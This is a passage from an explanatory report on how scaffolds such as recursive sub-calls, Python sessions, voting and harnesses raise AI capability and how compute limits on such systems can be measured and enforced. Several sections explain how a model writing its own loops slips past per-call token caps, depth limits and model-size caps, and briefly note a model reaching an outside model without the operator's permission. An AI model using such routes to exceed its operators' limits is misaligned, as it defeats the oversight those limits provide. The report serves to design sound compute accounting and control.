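3. The root writes code that inspects the variable, cuts it into slices and calls a model on any of them. The results go into new variables.
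4. The scaffold runs the code and shows the root only a shortened version of whatever it prints.
5. The root writes more code, and the cycle repeats until it gives a final answer or names a variable that contains one.

In one example in the system prompt, the code splits a long text into ten parts, sends each part to a model with the same question, and then sends the model the ten answers to combine. The root model only has to write the loop. It doesn't need to read the parts, and it doesn't need to write out the final answer because that can be a variable.

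A token cap restricts sub-calls much less when the model can make them from inside a program. If the example model had to write out every sub-call as text, at 100 tokens each, its 10,000-token cap would limit it to 100 sub-calls per reply. A 200-token loop can make one sub-call for every line of a document, or for every pair of lines. Zhang and colleagues note that the root model's window limits the number of rounds, since each round adds text to it. If a round adds 1,000 tokens, the example model has room for about 100 rounds, but each round can start any number of sub-calls.

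### Results with GPT-5

Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. At depth 0, the root has the Python session but cannot make sub-calls. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths it can call another complete system with its own Python session.

They tested these systems on four tasks. In OOLONG, the model answers questions about a long list of entries, which it must first classify by meaning. OOLONG-Pairs uses the same kind of data, but the model must find every pair of users that fits a description, such as both having asked about a number or a place. In BrowseComp+, the model must combine facts from several documents in a set of 1,000. In CodeQA, it answers multiple-choice questions about collections of code.

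| System | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) | OOLONG (131,000) | BrowseComp+ (6–11 million) | CodeQA (23,000–4.2 million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.1 | 44.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 |
| Repeated summarizing | 0.1 | 46.0 | 70.5 | 58.0 |
| OpenCode, with the prompt in a file | 4.8 | 52.0 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
| Python session, depth 0 | 43.9 | 36.0 | 88.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 1 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 91.3 | 62.0 |
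| Depth 2 | 65.5 | 56.5 | 92.0 | 66.0 |
| Depth 3 | 76.0 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 |

The scores for OOLONG-Pairs combine the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the system listed, and a perfect score is 100. GPT-5 scored 0.1 because of the amount of work the task involves. With 200 users, for example, it has to consider 19,900 pairs. The input itself fits in GPT-5's window, which holds 272,000 tokens, because it is only 32,000 tokens long. In the recursive system, sub-calls can classify the entries and code can then put the pairs together.

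Even on this task, most of the improvement at depth 1 came from the Python session, which raised the score from 0.1 to 43.9 without any sub-calls. One level of sub-calls added another 14 points. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 queries, so the exact differences between depths are somewhat uncertain.

Sub-calls made a clearer difference on OOLONG, where the Python session alone did worse than plain GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues observed that systems without sub-calls had to classify entries by keywords. Sub-calls let a program send the entries to a model that could classify them by meaning.

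For very long inputs, storage seems to matter more than recursion. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored highest on BrowseComp+ when it could read the documents from a file, but scored zero when they were in its prompt. Depth 0 was within four points of the best recursive result on the same task. With file access, OpenCode also beat the depth-1 system on CodeQA.

None of these systems was especially expensive on average. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 alone cost $0.16 per question, compared with $0.33 at depth 1 and $0.39 at depth 3. On BrowseComp+, depth 1 cost $0.99 per question. Sending all 6 to 11 million tokens through GPT-5-mini would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75, so the system, which first used code to narrow the search, usually passed only part of the text to a model.

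However, costs varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation on BrowseComp+ was $1.22, more than the average. According to Zhang and colleagues, the median run of their system was cheaper than the median run of the model alone, but a few runs in which the system struggled to find an answer raised the average. They list runaway sub-call costs among the problems left for later work.

The theorem about exponential time does not explain these gains, because recursion at a fixed depth of 1, 2 or 3 gives no more power than summarization, and the Python session makes the system universal anyway. Yet recursion at depth 1 scored 58.0 on OOLONG-Pairs, while repeated summarizing scored 0.1. The theorems describe what a system could do with an ideal model, whereas existing models lose details when they summarize and make mistakes when they handle too many items at once.

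### When deeper recursion hurts

The results were much less favourable with Qwen3-Coder-480B as the root model. It scored 48.0 on OOLONG at depth 1, but only 26.0 at depth 2 and 32.0 at depth 3, both below the 36.0 it scored alone. On CodeQA, it did best with no sub-calls. Its score on BrowseComp+, however, rose from 44.7 at depth 1 to 68.7 at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to programming errors, which this model made more often than GPT-5 did. Such errors can occur in more places when every sub-call can write programs too.

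A small reproduction in March 2026 also found that deeper recursion lowered scores. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, ran the system with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, on 20 questions from each of two tasks. One task, S-NIAH, requires finding a single phrase or number hidden in irrelevant text.

| System | S-NIAH, DeepSeek | S-NIAH, Kimi | OOLONG, DeepSeek | OOLONG, Kimi |
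| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| Depth 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| Depth 2 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

Wang found that DeepSeek scored 0.0 because the scoring program rejected its answers. DeepSeek had worked them out but written them as long explanations. The rise to 42.1 therefore doesn't show that recursion made DeepSeek better at the task.

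The evidence that depth 2 is worse than depth 1 is weak, because Wang ran each condition only once and each question is worth five points. On OOLONG, the differences amount to less than two questions for each model. Kimi's fall from 86.6 to 60.0 is harder to dismiss. Wang limited the OOLONG inputs to about 65,000 tokens, which Kimi could already handle well by itself, so the scaffold could add little and introduced several new ways to fail. In some runs, Kimi returned a line of Python instead of the answer.

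In one of DeepSeek's stranger failures, at depth 2, it was asked for the "magic numbers" in a text but ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. These are the numbers of protons or neutrons that make an atomic nucleus especially stable.

The run times differed far more than the scores. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds per question on S-NIAH by itself, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. The average number of tokens fell from 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2, so a limit on tokens would not have detected the extra time. Wang suggests that some runs failed early and others got stuck making one slow sub-call after another.

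Deeper recursion therefore doesn't reliably make a system more capable. It helped GPT-5 on a task that required an enormous number of comparisons, but it often hurt models that wrote code less reliably. Wasted sub-calls still use computation, though, so they matter when deciding whether a compute limit holds.

### A thousand sub-calls under the cap

Suppose the example model writes a 200-token loop that makes 1,000 sub-calls to the same model. Each sub-call reads 90,000 tokens and generates 10,000, within both the window and the cap. Together they generate 10<sup>7</sup> tokens, the same as a thousand ordinary calls. But if each sub-call can run a similar loop, each additional level multiplies the total by 1,000. The table includes only the calls at the deepest level, which account for almost all of the computation.

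| Depth | Sub-calls | Tokens generated | FLOP for generating | FLOP for reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>7</sup> | 2×10<sup>18</sup> | 1.8×10<sup>19</sup> |
| 2 | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> | 2×10<sup>21</sup> | 1.8×10<sup>22</sup> |
| 3 | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> | 2×10<sup>24</sup> | 1.8×10<sup>25</sup> |

A time limit would catch this only if the sub-calls ran one after another. At 100 tokens a second, a sub-call that generates 10,000 tokens takes 100 seconds, so 1,000 of them in sequence take about 28 hours. With enough hardware, they could all run at once and finish in a couple of minutes. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs in sequence but expect parallel sub-calls to make such systems much faster.

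A limit on the system's total FLOP would stop such a loop, because a program that takes 4×10<sup>13</sup> FLOP to write starts at least 2×10<sup>19</sup> FLOP of further work.

A cap on the size of the root doesn't restrict the sub-calls at all if they can go to a different model. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model for them to save money, but nothing in the design prevents a small root from calling a much larger model. Yang and colleagues, in their paper on long-horizon reasoning, recommend choosing a model to suit each part of the task, with larger ones for complex reasoning. (If a model reaches an outside model without permission, the operator may not even know that there is a sub-call to count.)

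The root can also leave nearly all of the reasoning to its sub-calls. Zhang and colleagues tried this on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many interdependent steps. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone and 50.6% with the Python session and sub-calls. The score rose to 65.6% when the prompt told the root to split each problem into parts, send every part to a sub-call and do none of the mathematics itself. The root then checked the answers, stored them in a dictionary and inserted them into later questions. Storing them avoids repeated work, as Yang and colleagues' memoization does. Similar advice without the Python session and sub-calls lowered GPT-5.2's score to 28.6%. A cap on the root's reasoning would not cover most of the reasoning in the system that scored 65.6%.

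A limit on depth doesn't bound the total either. Zhang and colleagues' scaffold enforces a maximum depth by turning any deeper request into an ordinary model call, but it doesn't limit the number of those calls. When they first gave Qwen3-Coder the prompt they had written for GPT-5, it made thousands of sub-calls on basic tasks. They added a warning to the prompt that sub-calls are expensive and that the model should combine its requests. This reduced the number of calls, but a warning works only as long as the model follows it. To make the limit firm, the scaffold's own code has to count every sub-call, including those that start inside a loop, and refuse any more when the budget runs out.

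## Measure how much the scaffold adds

In principle, a system with memory, an interpreter and sub-calls can run any algorithm, but only if the model makes no mistakes. Real models make mistakes, and even rare ones add up over a long job. How much a scaffold adds in practice depends largely on how well it prevents or corrects mistakes, which theorems about universality don't address.

### Small errors over many steps

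If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets s steps in a row right with probability p<sup>s</sup>. At 99.9% per step, it completes 1,000 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. It completes 10,000 steps without a mistake in about one run in 22,000, and a million steps effectively never.

This calculation assumes that a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. In many jobs, a failed test or an error message gives the model a chance to correct its mistake. But when nothing corrects the mistakes, using a better model has a limited effect. To complete a million steps without a mistake in 95% of attempts, the model would have to make fewer than one mistake in every 20 million steps.

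### A million moves without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>D</sup> − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading models could usually write out the solution for five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

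Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. Their scaffold handles each move separately:

1. It sends the model the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one.
2. The model replies with one move and the position that results.
3. The scaffold discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
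4. It collects more replies until one answer has k more votes than any other, then uses the winning position for the next move.

Suppose the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer. The right one then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)<sup>k</sup>).

When p is 99.9%, raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong move about 1,000 times less likely and requires only about one extra call per move.

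| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right | Calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | About 10<sup>−456</sup> | 1.05 million |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 3.15 million |

Meyerson and colleagues ran the whole puzzle with a required lead of three and got every move right. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. In preliminary tests, the reasoning model o3-mini made fewer mistakes per move, but they estimated that it would have cost much more to run. A cap on model size would hardly have affected this system.

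Voting works here because each call makes only one move. If a call had to make 10,000 moves, only one reply in 22,000 would be entirely right, and the scaffold would take a very long time to collect matching votes. According to Meyerson and colleagues' formula, this would increase the total cost more than 10,000-fold. Splitting the task also keeps each prompt short, which may be why the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks.

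The method fails if a wrong answer is the model's most likely output at some step, since more votes make that answer more likely to win. It also needs errors to be reasonably independent. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two runs of gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong. But in the full puzzle, some moves were much harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The rule about long replies helped with this. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused.

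Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the puzzle into moves, so the experiment tests whether a system can carry out a plan, not whether it can devise one. They acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle. If each call to the example model used 1,000 tokens, 3.15 million calls would take about 6×10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, while a short Python program could make the same moves in seconds. The 10,000-token cap on each call would allow both methods, but a cap on total FLOP could stop the voting system without stopping the program.

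If a program can recognize a right answer, the scaffold needs only one correct attempt rather than a majority. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 60 independent attempts, and the program can then pick out the correct answer. A majority vote might well choose a common wrong answer. This is one reason scaffolds help so much in programming, where the model can often run tests.

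### What to hold fixed in a comparison

To measure what a scaffold adds, an evaluator should run the same weights on the same tasks with and without it, and state the tools and number of tokens available in each case. If the model gets one reply without the scaffold and 60 with it, the difference in scores combines the benefit of better organization with the benefit of more computation. The evaluator can separate them by giving the model the same total number of tokens without the scaffold, perhaps over several attempts, or by plotting both scores against the tokens used.

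*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of how to state a budget. The paper comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In its main experiment, six models used the same simple scaffold on five sets of tasks, with five runs per task under each set of conditions. Each run had a budget of between 5 and 30 million tokens, which covered everything the tested model read and wrote, including its reasoning. The scaffold summarized older text once the context passed 130,000 tokens, and the model could submit up to 999 answers.

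They also varied the feedback. In one condition, the software showed the model whether each answer was right, and in the other it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. Someone with a new problem rarely has an answer key, so a scaffold that can keep trying until an answer is marked correct may look more useful than it would be in practice.

In the arithmetic experiment in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, agents scored 18 to 35 points higher than single models on the longest expressions. Both used the same weights and tasks but had different token budgets. The single model had one reply of at most 1,024 tokens, while the agent made two calls per operation, each with up to 512 tokens. The expression 15/5 + 19/3 has three operations, so it took six calls. An expression with 30 operations would take 60 calls, which allows the agent up to 30,720 tokens, thirty times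 as many as the single model.

The larger budget probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Across all 1,300 expressions, GLM4.5-air's accuracy rose from 72.9% as a single model to 83.4% with agents, and at most 11 of the single model's 352 failures came from replies that were too long. GLM4.5-air and Qwen3-8B also got eight attempts per problem, and one correct answer was enough to count as a success. Even then, the single models' accuracy fell towards zero on long expressions, while the agents stayed ahead.

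The agent's remaining mathematical errors were 60 wrong choices of operation and 66 wrong calculations. The scaffold wrote wrong values into memory without checking them, so every later step used them. Voting on each step, as in the Hanoi system, might have caught many of these errors, but would have needed still more calls.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Changing the scaffold can also make a large difference while reducing computation. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, not just on the share of games solved.

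In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score was 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, calls its scaffolds harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

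The two best scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is large at every setting.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
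| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

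OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that suggests why. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest actions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about one sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with this result.

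Astra had a scaffold in both cases, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% doesn't measure what it gains from having one. The gap also doesn't measure progress over time or separate the effect of preserving the reasoning from that of compacting the conversation. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the older model had used the Standard harness. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

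The theory of context managers doesn't predict such a large gap, because both systems are finite automata if each harness only chooses which text to carry forward in a window of fixed size. The difference was how often the model had to rediscover something it had already worked out. A token cap could easily favour the stronger system here, since it needs fewer tokens to finish the same games.

### Elaborate scaffolds and simple ones

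Building a more elaborate scaffold does not always bring large gains like these. METR is a research organization that measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task the agent completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026) compared coding products with its own general scaffolds and found no such gain.

With Anthropic's Opus 4.5, METR compared Claude Code to ReAct, a basic loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and continues. Claude Code has much more detailed prompts and can start sub-agents. When METR repeatedly resampled the data to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly a coin toss. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex came out ahead of METR's Triframe in only 14.5% of samples, which is also not a statistically significant difference. (Triframe is the more elaborate of those two,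 with separate sub-agents that advise, propose actions and rate them.)

For each model, both scaffolds had the same token budget, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR suspected that Claude Code needed more, but raising its budget to 32 million barely changed the result. Some failures came from using interactive products without a user. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended by offering further help.

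*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found larger differences. It tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, one wrote a plan before carrying it out, and one divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, while the difference for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

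The 28-point gap is less reliable than it appears. It excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct, the weakest scaffold for Opus on these tasks, also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds. Starace switched off extended reasoning for every model, so the planning scaffolds may have supplied some of the reasoning that the models would normally do themselves. He had predicted that the most capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this.

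The two studies are compatible. METR's agents all had tools and room for long runs, so its result doesn't show how they would do without a scaffold. Once a system has these basics, refining the scaffold may add little on software tasks and more on others. Starace also cites a study by Ndzomga, which covered 33 scaffolds and found that changing them affected the models' scores more than their ranking. Testing with one scaffold may therefore be enough to identify the best model, but not to determine whether a system can do a particular dangerous task.

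### Larger token budgets

A simple scaffold can become much more capable when it has more tokens to use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Around 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks took at least 10 million tokens for any model to solve. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

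Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. AISI estimated that the newest models have an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks roughly 2 hours long with 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks 14 hours long with 50 million. At 2×10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token, the example model would use about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per task with the larger budget, if the software had to compute from scratch every token it read.

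In an earlier study of cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so every doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same pattern from a model of reasoning as a random search through skills. Where this pattern holds, a limit on a task's total tokens restricts the system, but not in proportion. Halving the budget removes only the gain from one doubling, and cutting it to a thousandth removes the gain from about ten.

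A fixed token budget also becomes less restrictive as models improve. AISI gave each model 10 million tokens to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. AISI has kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens for some measurements because the newest models would otherwise succeed too often for it to estimate their time horizons.

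Extra tokens help on some tasks but not others. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

The result also depends on whether the tokens go into one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most on question-answering tests and least on tasks where the agent changes files or other parts of its environment. A limit on each run should therefore hold back a coding agent more than a question-answering system, unless the scaffold saves the agent's work so the next run can continue it.

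### Compute-equivalent gain

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing scaffolds across tests, since ten points may be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring improvements in training compute instead. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the scaffold or other technique. They calculate it as follows:

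1. Measure the performance p of a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute C.
2. Add the technique and measure the new performance p\*.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach p\*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3's training took about 20 times as much compute, so on those tests the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The table gives this estimate and three others, along with the extra computation each technique needs whenever someone uses the model.

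| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toolformer's tools | More than 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About the same |
| Chain of thought | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| An agent called LATS | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

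The last column matters as much as the gain. If parameters and training data grow in proportion, ten times the training compute produces a model about three times as large, which uses about three times as much compute per answer. The LATS agent uses 80 times as much compute per answer but needs no extra training. The agent uses less compute overall for someone who needs a few difficult answers, while the larger model uses less for a company that serves millions of users. A limit on training compute restricts only the larger model.

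Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments, so many of their figures are only lower bounds. They don't have high confidence in any single estimate. They also warn that a gain on one test doesn't make a model as useful overall as the extra training would, since training improves almost everything a model does, while a tool such as a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

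AISI's later results make it harder to assign a scaffold one fixed gain, because the benefit depends on the token budget and newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones. Some improvements may also have no measurable equivalent in training compute. To convert the gain from Astra's change of harness into training compute, someone would have to estimate how much more training would raise its score in the Standard harness from 62.7% to 99.9%, and ARC Prize's results provide no basis for that estimate.

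## Count computation across the whole system

A limit meant for a whole task has to cover every part of the system that works on the task, including parts that never generate a token. An operator who wants to set such a limit has to:

1. list every component that computes or stores anything during the task,
2. choose a unit for each component,
3. give the task one budget, which all sub-calls draw on,
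4. decide what happens when the budget runs out.

### Components and units

For the example system, the list starts with the main model, the model that answers sub-calls, the code interpreter, the notes file and any outside services, such as web search. It should also include models that work in the background, such as one that summarizes old text for the context manager. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a study of overspending by AI agents, describes an extreme case in which an agent framework used a model to observe the agent's runs, and a single call to that observer could take up to 2 million tokens.

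No single unit suits every component. FLOP works well for models, but the interpreter can run for a minute on fewer operations than the model needs for one token, so it adds almost nothing to the total. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) therefore sets a separate limit for each resource, for example 100,000 tokens, 50 requests to outside services, 10 rounds and $5 of external cost. If c<sub>i</sub> is the amount of resource i used so far and b<sub>i</sub> is its limit, then c<sub>i</sub> ≤ b<sub>i</sub> must hold for every i throughout the task. Using fewer tokens then doesn't allow a system to use more processor time.

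Money is a useful second unit for outside services, because the operator gets a bill but usually can't see the computation behind it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly for this reason. Cost and compute can also diverge. For example, machine-written training data takes a lot of computation but is much cheaper than human-written data, which takes almost none. The paper is about developing models, not using them, but the same divergence occurs within tasks. A query to a commercial database may cost a lot but use very little computation, while a sub-call to a free chatbot may use a lot of computation at no charge.

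### The tally for 1,000 sub-calls

In the earlier example, a 200-token loop makes 1,000 sub-calls, each reading 90,000 tokens and writing 10,000. Suppose the main model's prompt is 1,000 tokens long. If the sub-calls run one after another, the interpreter stays open for about 100,000 seconds. The table assumes the interpreter's processor core is busy the whole time, although it would mostly be waiting.

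| Component | Work | FLOP | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main model | Reads 1,000 tokens, writes 200 | 2.4×10<sup>14</sup> | 0.001% |
| Sub-calls, reading | 90 million tokens | 1.8×10<sup>19</sup> | 90% |
| Sub-calls, writing | 10 million tokens | 2×10<sup>18</sup> | 10% |
| Interpreter | 100,000 seconds on one core | At most 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.0005% |
| Total | | 2×10<sup>19</sup> | |

A cap on generated tokens leaves out nine tenths of this computation. Storage needs to be recorded separately. The replies contain 100 times as many tokens as the main model's context window can hold, and they take up 40 megabytes at about four bytes per token.

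### What the estimate leaves out

The rule of two FLOP per parameter per token leaves out the compute used for attention, which grows with the amount of earlier text the model uses to process each token. A standard model with 100 layers and internal vectors of 9,000 numbers has about 10<sup>11</sup> parameters. With prompts of 90,000 tokens, attention would raise the total from 2×10<sup>19</sup> to about 3.8×10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Many newer designs use less compute for attention, so an operator who doesn't know the design should treat the total as uncertain by a factor of about two.

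In a long job, the model may also read the same text many times, because an agent's scaffold usually resends the whole conversation after every tool call. If each of 100 rounds adds 1,000 tokens, the final conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received about 5 million tokens in total (1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000).

Anthropic's developer guide *Task budgets* gives a smaller example. An agent checks code for security problems in three requests and uses 19,000 tokens of its budget, because each piece of text counts only once. The three requests contain about 20,800 tokens of input and the model writes another 15,000, so it would process nearly 36,000 tokens if it reread everything.

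Providers often store, or cache, the results of processing text that comes up again so that the model doesn't have to reread it. Suppose all 1,000 sub-calls start with the same 80,000 tokens and differ only in the last 10,000. Perfect caching would reduce the computation used for reading from 1.8×10<sup>19</sup> to about 2×10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. An operator can't tell which figure is closer to the actual amount without knowing how much text the provider had cached.

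The count should also include failed and discarded work. Casper and colleagues recommend counting what the hardware actually does, including steps that turn out to be unnecessary. For a task, that includes sub-calls that crash and replies rejected in a vote. Casper and colleagues accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, if an itemized report explains each one.

### One budget for every sub-call

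When a model hands work to sub-agents, Ye and Tan require the sub-agents' budgets to add up to no more than the parent's. They also suggest keeping 10–15% in reserve. A task with 100 million tokens that holds back 10 million can start 900 of its 1,000 sub-calls at 100,000 tokens each. Unused tokens return to a common pool. If each of those sub-calls uses only 90,000 tokens, the pool gets 9 million back, enough for 90 more.

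The rule also limits total computation when sub-calls make their own sub-calls, which a cap on depth does not do. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that the limit holds for a system in which each agent's own use and its sub-agents' budgets must together fit within its share. Repeated attempts draw on the same share, so an agent gets no extra budget by failing and retrying. Software can check the allocation before any model runs, but only if the plan for which agents will delegate to which is set in advance. A model that writes its own loop during the task provides no such plan, so the scaffold has to check each sub-call as the loop requests it.

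Allocating token budgets correctly doesn't by itself stop agents from exceeding them, because the exact number of tokens a call uses is known only after it ends. Ye and Tan tested three agents that researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. Ye and Tan still report no violations of the allocation rule, because it compares the budgets assigned, not the tokens used.

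Khan's solution is to reserve the maximum computation each call could use, refuse the call if that exceeds the remaining budget, and return the unused part afterwards. The per-call cap is useful here because the example model can write at most 10,000 tokens per call, so the scaffold can calculate the maximum in advance.

However, reserving the maximum ties up a lot of money. Khan's default method sets aside four to six times the actual cost. Khan also warns that providers of some reasoning models, including Anthropic's, charge for hidden reasoning that the output cap doesn't limit. Anthropic's documentation contradicts this and describes the cap as an enforced limit on total output tokens.

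Parallel sub-calls can exceed the budget even when each one checks it first. If there is room for one more call and 1,000 processes check at the same moment, all of them may pass the check and start. In Khan's test of this pattern, agents with an unprotected counter exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. A counter with a lock, which lets only one process at a time check and subtract, prevented this in all 30. Khan's own program, written in Rust, also prevents it, because the compiler rejects code that copies a budget or reuses it after passing it on.

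Lost replies cause a subtler error. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a budget for two payments, divided between workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends one too, but the reply is lost, so the controller assumes that A has failed and returns A's share to the budget. B uses that share to make a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three.

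A task can also exceed its computation budget when abandoned sub-calls keep running. Suppose the scaffold stops waiting for 100 of the 1,000 sub-calls, returns their budgets and starts replacements. If the provider finishes the originals anyway, the task exceeds its budget by 10%.

Zhu and Wang propose keeping an uncertain charge reserved until the provider confirms what happened, and never returning it to the budget if no confirmation comes. A task may therefore have to stop while part of its budget is still reserved. They also warn against counting the same budget twice when branches rejoin. If two branches refer a third agent to the same million tokens, that agent can use only one million. Their evidence consists of proofs, automated checks of small cases and tests with simulated crashes, so it is still unknown how well the scheme works in a commercial system.

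### When the budget runs out

The simplest rule is to end the task when the compute budget runs out. In *FutureWeaver* (2025), the orchestrator, which is the model that hands out the work, continues until it has a solution or has used up the budget. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a sub-agent instead pauses when either its own budget or the total budget runs out, keeps its history and reports back to the orchestrator. This saves unfinished work, but any extra budget for the sub-agent has to come out of the same total, or the system could exceed its limit by pausing and resuming.

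When the scaffold stops the models, it should also end any programs they started that are still running, cancel outstanding sub-calls and record what remains in storage, since a later task could continue from it.

Some systems also tell the model how much of its budget is left, so that it can finish within it. Ye and Tan call this soft enforcement, because the model may ignore the information. They tested it alongside hard limits on 70 programming problems. One version had a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and was shown how much it had used. The other had no token limit and up to six rounds. The limited version used an average of 3,461 tokens, compared with 34,606 for the other. It solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

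The reported variance is too small for any run of the limited version to have reached 50,000 tokens, so the savings must have come from the limit on rounds and the information about the budget. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a hard token cap affects a system that reaches it.

### What current products let an operator cap

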